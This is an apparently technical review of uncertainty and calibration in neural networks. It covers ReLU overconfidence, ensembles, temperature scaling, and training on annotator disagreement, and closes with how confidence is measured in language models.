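A network's confidence can also rise as inputs get further from the training data. For example, suppose a classifier takes one measurement, $x$, computes the score $z = 2x$, and has training examples at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Its confidence is 88% on those examples but 99.995% at $x = 5$, where it has none.

The same happens with any number of classes if each score is a weighted sum $v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Multiplying an input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ gives class $k$ the probability

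$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}.$$

If class $k$ has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, every exponent becomes more negative as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 1.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) extended this to deep networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Most image classifiers at the time used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region its scores are weighted sums. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. A line going outward in a fixed direction therefore crosses only finitely many borders before staying in one region, where the argument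 for weighted sums applies. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that final region.

Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it only increases the distance from the training data at which the classifier becomes overconfident. Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because their scores all approach zero far from the training examples, which makes the class probabilities equal.

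The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real pictures. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photos of house numbers and 76% on the mostly different objects of CIFAR-100. Even on the unfamiliar images, its confidence was far above the 10% that would reflect a complete lack of evidence.

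They then trained a network to give equal probabilities to noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence as far as possible. Confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 76%. The training lowered confidence only on images that look nothing like the familiar classes, so it did not help with images such as a lion, which resembles a house cat.

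In 2025, Lane still listed ReLUs among the explanations of overconfidence, but only for inputs far from the training data. For closer inputs, the choice of rule matters more.

### Averaging over several rules

A Bayesian neural network is meant to avoid committing to one rule. It weights the prediction from each possible set of parameters $\theta$ by the probability of that set given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

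$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

If the pupil rule and the face rule start out equally probable and fit the training data equally well, they are still equally probable after training, and the lion gets a probability of about 50% for each class.

Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds between two rules by the ratio of how well they predict the labels. When the rules fit equally well, that ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. If the network began with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the pupil rule, it will still have those odds after training on a million house cats and dogs, and it will call the lion a dog with about 99% confidence. Taylor tried to limit this problem by proposing that no serious rule should start with far too low a probability.

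Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the true probability distribution over the weights with a simpler one, often an independent bell curve for each weight. Dropout, originally a way to reduce memorization, switches off random units during training. If researchers leave it on afterward and run the same input many times, the answers vary, and they can use the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to whole functions, and Taylor and colleagues saw this result as progress.

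An ensemble is simpler still. It averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained from a different random start. This requires no Bayesian theory, though the networks can be seen as a small sample of the rules that fit the data.

### Separating disagreement from doubt

The division of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts takes a simple form for an ensemble. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from member $m$ of $M$, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The entropy of the average is

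$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log \bar{p}_k.$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the members leaves

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log \frac{p_{mk}}{\bar{p}_k}.$$

The right side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from their mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members give the same probabilities. Total entropy is therefore the members' own doubt plus their disagreement. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the results for three possible ensembles are:

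| Members' probabilities for "cat" and "dog" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half say 100% and 0%, half say 0% and 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All say 1% and 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

An ensemble should produce the top row for an evenly disputed photograph. For the lion, it produces the middle row if half its members learned the pupil rule and half learned the face rule. If they all learned the pupil rule, it produces the bottom row for both the lion and an ordinary dog, so nothing computed from these outputs can distinguish the two.

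Adding networks to an ensemble helps only if training sometimes produces the other rule. Suppose each training run independently has a 90% chance of learning the pupil rule. All the networks will then share that rule in 59% of five-network ensembles and 35% of ten-network ensembles. If the chance is 99.9%, they will all share it in 99% of ten-network ensembles.

Simplicity bias can push that probability close to 100%. Shah and colleagues trained ensembles on their artificial data, and the ensembles still relied exclusively on the simplest feature. The ensembles were somewhat more accurate when several features were equally simple, because their members then made different errors. An ensemble of tank classifiers that all learned brightness would be no better than a single classifier.

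### Ensembles under distribution shift

Averaging helps where ensemble members do differ. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on images, text and advertising data. The ImageNet tests used ResNet-50 and 80 sets of corrupted photographs, covering 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) over those sets, and the median Brier score, which also reflects accuracy. Lower is better for all three.

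| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile of ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

The ensemble was best on every measure. Dropout improved calibration but had a worse Brier score than a single network. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members, and on CIFAR-10 a single network with twice as many filters did not match the ensemble. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

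Every method got worse as the corruption grew stronger. The ranking of the methods also depended on the data. For predicting ad clicks, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097, and temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. Variational inference, the most directly Bayesian method in the comparison, did best on shifted images of handwritten digits. But the researchers had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet, and it performed poorly on the advertising data.

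The hardest test used bacterial DNA. The classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria, and the test data also included 60 classes absent from the training data, for which every answer was wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

These figures are for networks from 2019. Hekler and colleagues found that some newer networks become better calibrated under shift, even without averaging. The corruption tests also leave the correct label unchanged, so they measure whether confidence falls along with accuracy, not whether an ensemble detects that its training data support two rules.

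### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothes

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced a data set to test whether a classifier can tell the two sources of uncertainty apart. Ambiguous-MNIST contains images that resemble two digits at once, such as a shape between a 4 and a 9. A generative network makes them by encoding two real digits as lists of numbers, blending the lists and decoding the result (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). Classifiers train on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits called Dirty-MNIST. The test then adds Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes the classifiers have never seen. Each model's predictions should be uncertain for the ambiguous digits, while the clothes should produce signs of missing knowledge.

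The entropy of a single network's probabilities was high for ambiguous digits and low for clear ones. For pictures of clothes, the entropy was arbitrary, and the same picture could get a low value from one network and a high value from another trained on the same data. In a simpler demonstration with one-dimensional inputs, an ensemble of five networks had high total entropy for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, but the disagreement among the networks was high only for the unfamiliar ones.

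Mukhoti and colleagues also proposed a method that needs only one network. A network converts each image into a list of features before computing its final scores. After training, their method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and treats an image as unfamiliar if its features fall where the training data are sparse. It still uses the softmax probabilities to measure ambiguity. A standard test measures how often a randomly chosen image of a house number gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. The method scored 97.9% on this test, compared with 94.4% for softmax entropy and 97.2% for the disagreement of five networks.

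The method fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, mapped the clothes to the same features as digits. A ResNet with limits on how strongly its layers can stretch their inputs kept the two apart. Simplicity bias can cause the same failure. If a network has kept only the shape of the pupils, a lion's features will lie among those of dogs, where training data are plentiful.

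Disagreement had no clear advantage over total entropy on the usual photograph collections. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, total entropy was slightly better at detecting house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, and disagreement was slightly better at detecting a third collection. Mukhoti and colleagues note that these collections contain few ambiguous images, so confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity has little effect there.

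*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls Dirty-MNIST the primary community standard for evaluating both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian networks. The paper aims to make such networks smaller by storing their weights with less precision, and it judges partly by visual inspection whether the two uncertainties remain separate. But the benchmark is an easy test of inductive ambiguity, because a shirt looks nothing like a digit. A closer equivalent of the lion would be an image that two rules classify differently even though both classify every training digit correctly. The correlations that Kirchhof and colleagues cite suggest that the two uncertainties are much harder to separate elsewhere.

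### Training models to differ

If random starts don't produce different rules, a developer can deliberately train models to use different ones. Morwani and colleagues train models one after another, each on features that the earlier ones did not use. On the stacked images of digits and vehicles, a second model would have to learn the vehicles. It would then visibly disagree with the first model on an image of a one stacked on a car. Morwani and colleagues report that their ensembles were much more robust to random noise in the input, but that does not test whether disagreement among the models reveals missing data.

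The method known as Diversify and Disambiguate trains models to disagree on unlabelled inputs. In general terms, two models $f$ and $g$ can be trained to minimize

$$\text{loss}_f + \text{loss}_g + \lambda \cdot \text{agreement on unlabelled inputs},$$

where the two losses come from the labelled data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the last term. If the unlabelled collection contains lions, one model can use pupils and the other faces. Both then classify every labelled image correctly and contradict each other on the lions. A person who labels a single lion can tell which model to keep.

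The collection must contain images on which the two rules give different answers. If it holds only more house cats and dogs, the pupil rule and the face rule agree on every image. The models can then disagree only if at least one of them misclassifies a clear image, so the extra term rewards mistakes and does not help them learn the second rule. Unlabelled pictures are much cheaper than labelled ones, but someone still has to collect them from the places where the classifier will be used.

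### How far the Bayesian hope has been met

Taylor and colleagues wrote of Bayesian classifiers that "the trick is having the right variables" and asked under what conditions such classifiers would find the important ambiguities. Later experiments have partly answered that question. Training a classifier repeatedly can reveal an ambiguity if the runs learn different rules and disagree, but not if they all learn the same shortcut. Neural networks learn their own variables, so people don't have to choose them, but because of simplicity bias a network may not learn the one it needs.

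Ensembles have been a real improvement in practice, and they owe little to Bayesian theory. They are still far from eliminating significant mistakes, as the bacterial DNA shows. A system that consulted a person whenever the models in its ensemble disagreed could also ask for help too often, since two copies of ResNet-50 disagree on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. It would still miss every error that the models share.

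Taylor and colleagues also considered systems that would find ambiguities without comparing separate rules, such as a single joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Such a distribution would represent uncertainty only about the answers, but they expected it to be infeasible to calculate exactly. Measuring how densely the training data cover an input's features also avoids comparing rules, but the result depends on which features the network has learned.

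For now, D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any behavior that ordinary test data do not check, such as performance on a new type of camera. A developer who thinks of lions can photograph some and test the classifier on the photos, but the developer may not think of the missing case, as Soares's example of the happy dolls shows.

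## Can records of human disagreement correct the confidence?

Records of how people disagreed can easily correct a classifier's average confidence, even after training has finished. Teaching the classifier which inputs are ambiguous is harder and seems to require training on many labels for each input.

### Temperature scaling

The most common correction leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its probabilities afterward. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

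$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even and one below 1 makes them less even, but neither changes accuracy. For the photograph with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19.

To find the temperature, a developer sets aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, records its scores for them, and searches for the value with the lowest log loss:

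$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. Setting the slope to zero gives a condition that the best temperature must meet:

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

The left side adds up the scores of the labelled classes. The right side averages each example's class scores, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, and adds up these averages. An overconfident classifier puts too much probability on its highest-scoring class, which makes the right side too large, and raising the temperature brings it down. The equation covers the whole set of examples at once, so errors on different inputs can cancel, as they can in the expected calibration error (ECE).

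### Votes and annotator distributions as targets

The result also depends on which labels the developer uses. In the three-cluster example by Tao and colleagues, scaling on voted labels worsened calibration against the true probabilities. Two other standard methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, raised the ECE by about as much. Platt scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and histogram binning replaces a confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin.

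That example makes ordinary temperature scaling look worse than it usually is. Tao and colleagues also tested it on eight combinations of network and data set, and it improved calibration against the annotator distribution in all eight, though not by enough.

Two of the data sets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, have real records of disagreement. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues describe CIFAR-10H in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They had 2,571 online workers each sort 200 photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set into its ten classes. After they removed 14 workers who did badly on obvious images, they had 511,400 judgments, or about 51 for each of the 10,000 photographs. ChaosNLI, the collection of disputed sentence pairs with 100 votes each, contains far more ambiguity.

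The table gives the ECE against labels drawn from the annotator distribution. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST are collections of skin lesion images.

| Data set | Network | No scaling | Scaled on votes | Scaled on annotator distributions | Scaled on one random annotation per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-50 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10H | ViT-B/16 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
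| ChaosNLI | RoBERTa-Large | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| ChaosNLI | DeBERTa-v3 | 0.360 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| ISIC 2019 | EfficientNet-B4 | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| ISIC 2019 | ViT-S/16 | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.346 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| DermaMNIST | ViT-S/16 | 0.376 | 0.247 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 97.3% on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling gave it a temperature of 2.03 when fitted to votes and 3.18 when fitted to annotator distributions. More flexible methods did not make up for fitting to votes. Dirichlet calibration computes each new score as a weighted sum of all the old ones, which takes 110 parameters for ten classes. It left the ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.045 when fitted to votes, slightly worse than temperature scaling, and 0.013 when fitted to annotator distributions.

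The last column shows the most useful result for developers: one randomly chosen annotation per input worked as well as all 51 or 100, because the method estimates a single number from thousands of inputs. Individual annotations are noisy, but on average they occur in the right proportions, whereas a majority vote always discards the minority labels. Developers who pay 51 people to label each photograph and keep only the most common label therefore get worse calibration than if they had asked one person.

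The skin lesion results are weaker evidence because the annotators are synthetic. Tao and colleagues generated nine labels per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. For ISIC 2019, they used a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, with an average agreement of 75% taken from a published study. In this table, a melanoma receives the label "melanoma" 73% of the time and "mole" 14% of the time, whatever the image looks like. The synthetic labels therefore cannot test whether a method tells obvious melanomas from difficult ones.

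### The two propositions

Tao and colleagues support their experiments with two main propositions, one of which is that temperature scaling on votes sets the temperature too low. It concerns ambiguous inputs for which the classifier gives the winning label a higher probability than the share of annotators who chose it. On those inputs, votes pull the temperature down, for the same reason that they mislead training, while annotator distributions pull it up.

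The condition for the best temperature shows that this result holds under even weaker assumptions. Using the annotator distribution replaces the score of the winning label with an average of the scores of all the labels people chose. If the classifier's top class is also the annotators' top class, any dissent lowers this average, so the temperature must rise to satisfy the condition. Only inputs that the classifier gets wrong can have the opposite effect, and those were 2.7% of the total for the ResNet-50. The proposition therefore holds for accurate classifiers.

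The other proposition is that the error grows with the amount of disagreement. This follows almost directly from its assumption that the classifier's confidence does not depend on how ambiguous an input is. For example, at a constant confidence of 95%, a classifier is 15 percentage points too confident where 80% of annotators agree and 35 points too confident where 60% agree.

But a good classifier should be less confident on ambiguous inputs. If its confidence fell from 95% to 75% between those two groups, the gap would stay at 15 points. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues argue that this drop in confidence would make the error grow even faster. This seems mistaken, because lower confidence would bring the classifier closer to the annotators' level of agreement. The proof also does not account for inputs on which almost everyone agrees. At a constant confidence of 95%, the error shrinks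 from 5 points to zero as agreement falls from 100% to 95%.

Their measurements are more convincing than the proof. They sorted test inputs by how much annotators disagreed, for three combinations of network and data set. In all three, the error of the temperature-scaled classifiers rose steadily with disagreement. On ChaosNLI the error was between 19 and 25 points, though the overall ECE after scaling on votes was about half as large.

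### What a single temperature cannot do

In the earlier example, 99% of annotators agree on 900 clear inputs and 60% agree on 100 ambiguous ones. Suppose a two-class classifier always picks the majority label with 99.9% confidence. It is never wrong when measured against the majority votes, so scaling on those votes would push its confidence toward 100%. Scaling on the annotator distributions gives a temperature of 2.3, which lowers every confidence to 95.1%, the average level of agreement. The ECE falls to about zero, but the classifier's confidence is still 35 points too high on the ambiguous inputs and is now 4 points too low on the clear ones.

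With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how a classifier ranks its inputs by confidence, so an ambiguous input that had higher confidence than a clear one before scaling still does afterward. With more classes the ranking can shift, but usually not by much. The ResNet-50 results on CIFAR-10H are consistent with this: replacing votes with annotator distributions reduced ECE by about two-thirds but lowered the Brier score only from 0.112 to 0.110.

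The ranking is more useful on some datasets than on others. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained the language model DeBERTa on the majority labels of ChaosNLI. The correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of the annotators' votes was 0.487 before temperature scaling and 0.491 afterward. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments. The correlation between confidence and disagreement was much weaker, with a magnitude of about 0.12, and a more flexible correction barely changed it. Using a model's uncertainty to detect disputed comments worked little better than chance.

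Tao and colleagues tried to solve this by predicting a separate temperature for each input from features of its scores, such as the gap between the top two. On the ResNet-50, the ECE was 0.044, no better than with one temperature. They say this is because a model's uncertainty is "only weakly correlated with annotator disagreement". However, they fitted the method to votes, which contain no information about disagreement, so separate temperatures might still work with better labels.

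*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that even the best temperature can fail when classes overlap. The proof covers networks that fit every training label with high confidence and whose scores change little near a training example. Suppose such a network has 100 classes and is given an image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. It gives "cat" a score of 10 and every other class 0. The best temperature, about 2.2, lowers "cat" to 50% but divides the rest evenly among the other 99 classes, so "dog" gets about 0.5% instead of 50%.

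In general, for $k$ classes, Chidambaram and Ge show that the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the scaled ones is at least

$$c\left(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{k}\right)\log k,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for classes that overlap completely to 1 for classes that don't overlap. With many classes and substantial overlap, this is no better than random guessing, up to a constant factor. The ECE would not reveal the problem in the example, since an answer of "cat" at 50% is right half the time. The network's mistake is in how it divides the other 50%.

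### Training on annotator distributions

A network can learn the annotators' shares directly if developers use them as training targets, often called soft labels. If $\pi_k$ is the share of annotators who chose class $k$, the slope of the log loss becomes $p_k - \pi_k$ instead of $p_k - y_k$. Repeated training on the blurred photograph therefore moves the predicted probability to 0.6 and no further.

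Peterson and colleagues tested this by training eight convolutional network designs on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images at a time. They used CIFAR-10's 50,000 original training images as the test set, where average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% and log loss fell from about 0.7 to 0.5. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their second-ranked class also matched people's second choice about 5% more often.

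The benefit was larger on unfamiliar images. One test set contained related animals from ImageNet, such as zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer". Accuracy on it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%, and log loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. This is encouraging for inductive ambiguity, but the networks still misclassified almost half the images, and votes on house cats and dogs contain no direct information about lions.

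Collecting many labels also corrects mistakes in the original ones, which could account for part of the improvement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They recruited 480 people to judge handwritten digits from MNIST and blended digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. Each image received about six sets of answers, which the researchers averaged into a soft label.

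A neural network generated the original labels of Ambiguous-MNIST, and the most popular human label differed from the original on about a third of the images. Anyone who uses this data set to test whether a classifier recognizes ambiguity is therefore partly testing whether it agrees with another network.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained small networks on the original labels, on new majority labels and on soft labels. For LeNet on disputed images from Ambiguous-MNIST, the new majority labels raised accuracy by 4.4 points and soft labels raised it by another 4.4. The KL divergence between the network's predictions and the annotators' vote shares fell from 0.91 with majority labels to 0.48 with soft labels. It hardly changed on images where everyone agreed. Soft labels helped calibration mainly where people disagreed, and six annotators per image were enough to show this. The result may not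 hold for larger networks or more complex images, which the experiment did not test.

Kohli shows more directly that soft labels can teach a model which inputs are ambiguous. Training on all 100 votes raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' from 0.487 to 0.643 on new sentence pairs. To check that the model was not just learning the habits of particular annotators, Kohli trained it on votes from 80 annotators and tested it against votes from the other 20. The correlation was 0.577, compared with 0.425 for majority labels.

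This benefit required more annotators than a good average match did. The table shows how much of the improvement from 100 annotators remained with fewer:

| Annotators per input | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes can estimate. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to measure. In a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, three annotators similarly gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in correlation.

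Experiments with fewer labels per example had weaker results. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech in posts with at most five labels each. Soft labels improved calibration slightly, but the model still gave high confidence to most posts on which annotators disagreed.

Bisharat and colleagues had five labels for each of 9,553 comments, and all five matched on only 4.1% of them. The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the uncorrected model's Brier score and the best score that such noisy labels allow. Temperature scaling on majority labels closed 50% of the gap. A 12-parameter correction fitted to the annotator distributions closed 67%, and adding training on the distributions raised this to 70%. On two other data sets, about irony and abuse of chatbots, temperature scaling closed 63% and 27%. The 12-parameter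 correction didn't improve on it, and training on the distributions added about five points.

Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting general overconfidence. Training on the distributions did not help the model find disputed comments, whereas it did in Kohli's experiment. One reason may be that five votes measure disagreement poorly. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of three votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, and with ten votes the correlation rises to 0.74. A model that predicted disagreement perfectly would still appear mediocre when judged on so few votes, though its correlation would probably be higher than 0.12.

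### Label smoothing and mixup

Two training techniques produce soft labels without any extra annotators. With label smoothing, the target for class $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $\alpha$ is the part of the weight that is spread evenly over the $K$ classes. Every input gets the same amount of doubt. Kohli tested five values of $\alpha$ on ChaosNLI, and the entropy correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489, about the same as with ordinary majority labels. The KL divergence from the annotators' votes shows why. The table divides the test pairs into thirds by how much annotators disagreed, and lower values are better:

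| Training labels | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Annotator distribution | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Strong smoothing gave lower error than real disagreement records on the most disputed pairs, where votes are split almost evenly, but more than twice as much error on the least disputed pairs.

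Smoothing can still make confidence more accurate on average. Tao and colleagues combined it with temperature scaling, setting $\alpha$ to the average probability that the classifier gave to labels other than the voted one. This requires no records of disagreement, yet it reduced the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.043 to 0.016. It works only if that average happens to be close to the average share of annotators who chose another label. For one network on ISIC 2019, the method produced a temperature of 3.98 instead of the 2.68 obtained from the annotator distributions, and the ECE fell only from 0.170 to 0.155.

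Mixup trains a network on blends of two inputs, $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion. For an equal blend of a cat image and a dog image, the network is trained to give each class half the probability, which prevents it from being certain everywhere between its training examples. Chidambaram and Ge prove that a version of mixup keeps the error below a fixed limit no matter how much the classes overlap, provided the overlapping pairs of classes are far enough from one another.

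The experiments created overlap by giving some training images the label of another class. When half the labels of one class in each pair were changed, a network with temperature scaling had a log loss of 5.95 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.77 for mixup. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 4.18 and 1.50.

These comparisons probably understate how well temperature scaling can work. A high enough temperature always makes the probabilities of the ten classes nearly equal, which gives a log loss of about 2.30, so a well-chosen temperature should do no worse than that. In a test with two heavily overlapping classes, temperature scaling had a log loss of 4.30, although equal probabilities would have given 0.69. The search for the temperature most likely stopped too early. Mixup was less well calibrated than temperature scaling when the classes were easy to separate, with an ECE of 0.116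 compared with 0.041 in the two-class test with the least overlap.

Mixup's labels also may not match what people see. Peterson and colleagues point out that mixup applies the same rule to every pair of classes, although people confuse cats with dogs far more often than cats with trucks. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, earlier research found that people's labels for blended images do not follow the mixing proportions.

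### Disagreement as information or error

All these methods assume that disagreement reflects real ambiguity, but some of it comes from carelessness. Peterson and colleagues showed each worker an obvious image after every 20 photographs and excluded workers who got fewer than 75% of the obvious images right. A worker who clicked at random on one photograph in ten would have passed about 95% of the time. If one judgment in 20 was a random click, 4.5% of the labels would be wrong even on unambiguous photographs. That is almost as large as the ResNet-50's original ECE of 0.050, so some of the model's apparent overconfidence on CIFAR-10H could come from workers' mistakes.

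Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for the disagreement in ChaosNLI, because the disagreement is much larger and the makers controlled quality strictly, as Baan and colleagues note. Pavlovic and colleagues reduced careless answers by excluding anyone who failed one of three checks. They also let people choose "unsure", which helps distinguish doubt from a wrong click.

Statistical models can estimate each annotator's reliability and infer the most probable true label. But these models often assume that every input has one correct label, and Kohli found that they remove much of the disagreement that a classifier should learn. Bisharat and colleagues chose not to filter annotators by reliability because filtering would impose a view about whose judgments are valid.

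*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) defends the use of annotator distributions more generally. It argues that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in perception, and that the share of many annotators who choose a label estimates its probability better than any single vote does. The argument is convincing when the question is how people would judge something, such as whether a comment is abusive.

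Using records of human disagreement to correct confidence is less convincing when annotators could be wrong about a fact. If 70% of dermatologists call a lesion a mole, the chance that a biopsy would find a mole could be much higher or lower. Even MNIST has such cases. Its original labels record which digit the writer meant to write, and Pavlovic and colleagues describe a 7 that most people read as a 1. For such an image, 90% confidence in "1" could match the share of people who read it as a 1 but be badly wrong about what the writer meant. Developers therefore have to decide what the confidence should predict before they choose the labels.

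### Whose judgments, and at what cost

Even careful annotators may not represent the people a classifier affects. Bisharat and colleagues examined a data set in which men and women judged whether short texts were ironic. Men called 32% of the texts ironic and women 30%, but the two groups' majority labels differed on 26% of all the texts. If all the men call a text ironic and none of the women do, an even split suggests that everyone finds the text unclear, although nobody does.

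A model trained on the combined majority labels matched men's judgments better than women's, with Brier scores of 0.283 and 0.318. Training on the combined distribution and then calibrating improved these to 0.205 and 0.244, but the gap remained. A single prediction for each text cannot match two groups that disagree about it. Researchers have built models that predict each annotator's answer separately, which could represent both groups. Training these models requires a record of who gave each label, which most data sets don't include, and somebody still has to decide whose judgment the system should follow.

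Repeated labels also cost money. Peterson and colleagues paid each worker $1.50, which came to about $3,900 for 10,000 small photographs. At the same rate, 51 labels for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would cost about $500,000. Specialists such as radiologists charge far more than online workers.

How many labels a developer needs depends on the purpose. Tao and colleagues needed one random annotation per image to correct average confidence, and about 250 images were enough to bring the ECE on CIFAR-10H below 0.02. Bisharat and colleagues found that their 12-parameter correction could be fitted as well with one label per comment as with five. These corrections cost no more than ordinary labelling. Kohli's results suggest that teaching a model which inputs are ambiguous takes 20 to 50 labels for each training input, though the number may differ for other tasks. Developers who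 already collect several labels per input can save part of the cost of these labels by keeping the individual answers, which they often discard after the vote.

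## Do language models recognise ambiguous inputs?

A language model's internal state often contains some sign that a question is unclear, and some models report low confidence when prompted to rate their own answers. But they rarely respond with a clarifying question unless prompted to. The usual measures of their confidence also become much less reliable when a question has several valid answers or leaves out information that only the user can supply.

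### How to read confidence from a language model

An image classifier gives a single probability for "cat", but a language model gives a probability for every token it writes and can word the same answer in many ways, so researchers have to decide what counts as its confidence. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) sort methods for measuring confidence by the point in the model's computation where each one takes its measurement.

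The simplest measure multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens. Three tokens at 90% each give the answer a probability of 73%, but ten such tokens give only 35%. Long answers therefore get a low probability even when every token was nearly certain, so some methods average over the tokens instead.

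The product also depends on wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "The capital is Paris" 0.3 and "It's Paris" 0.2. None of the three looks certain, although they all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy corrects for this. Researchers sample several answers, use a second model to check which ones imply each other, and treat each group $C$ as a single answer with the combined probability:

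$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\,\ln p(C \mid x)$$

For the three wordings, the ordinary entropy is 1.03 and the semantic entropy is zero. Simpler methods measure only how similar the sampled answers are to one another. They don't need probabilities, so they also work on commercial models that don't provide them.

Researchers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, often by showing it the question and its answer and requesting a number between 0 and 1. Finally, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes before it chooses a token.

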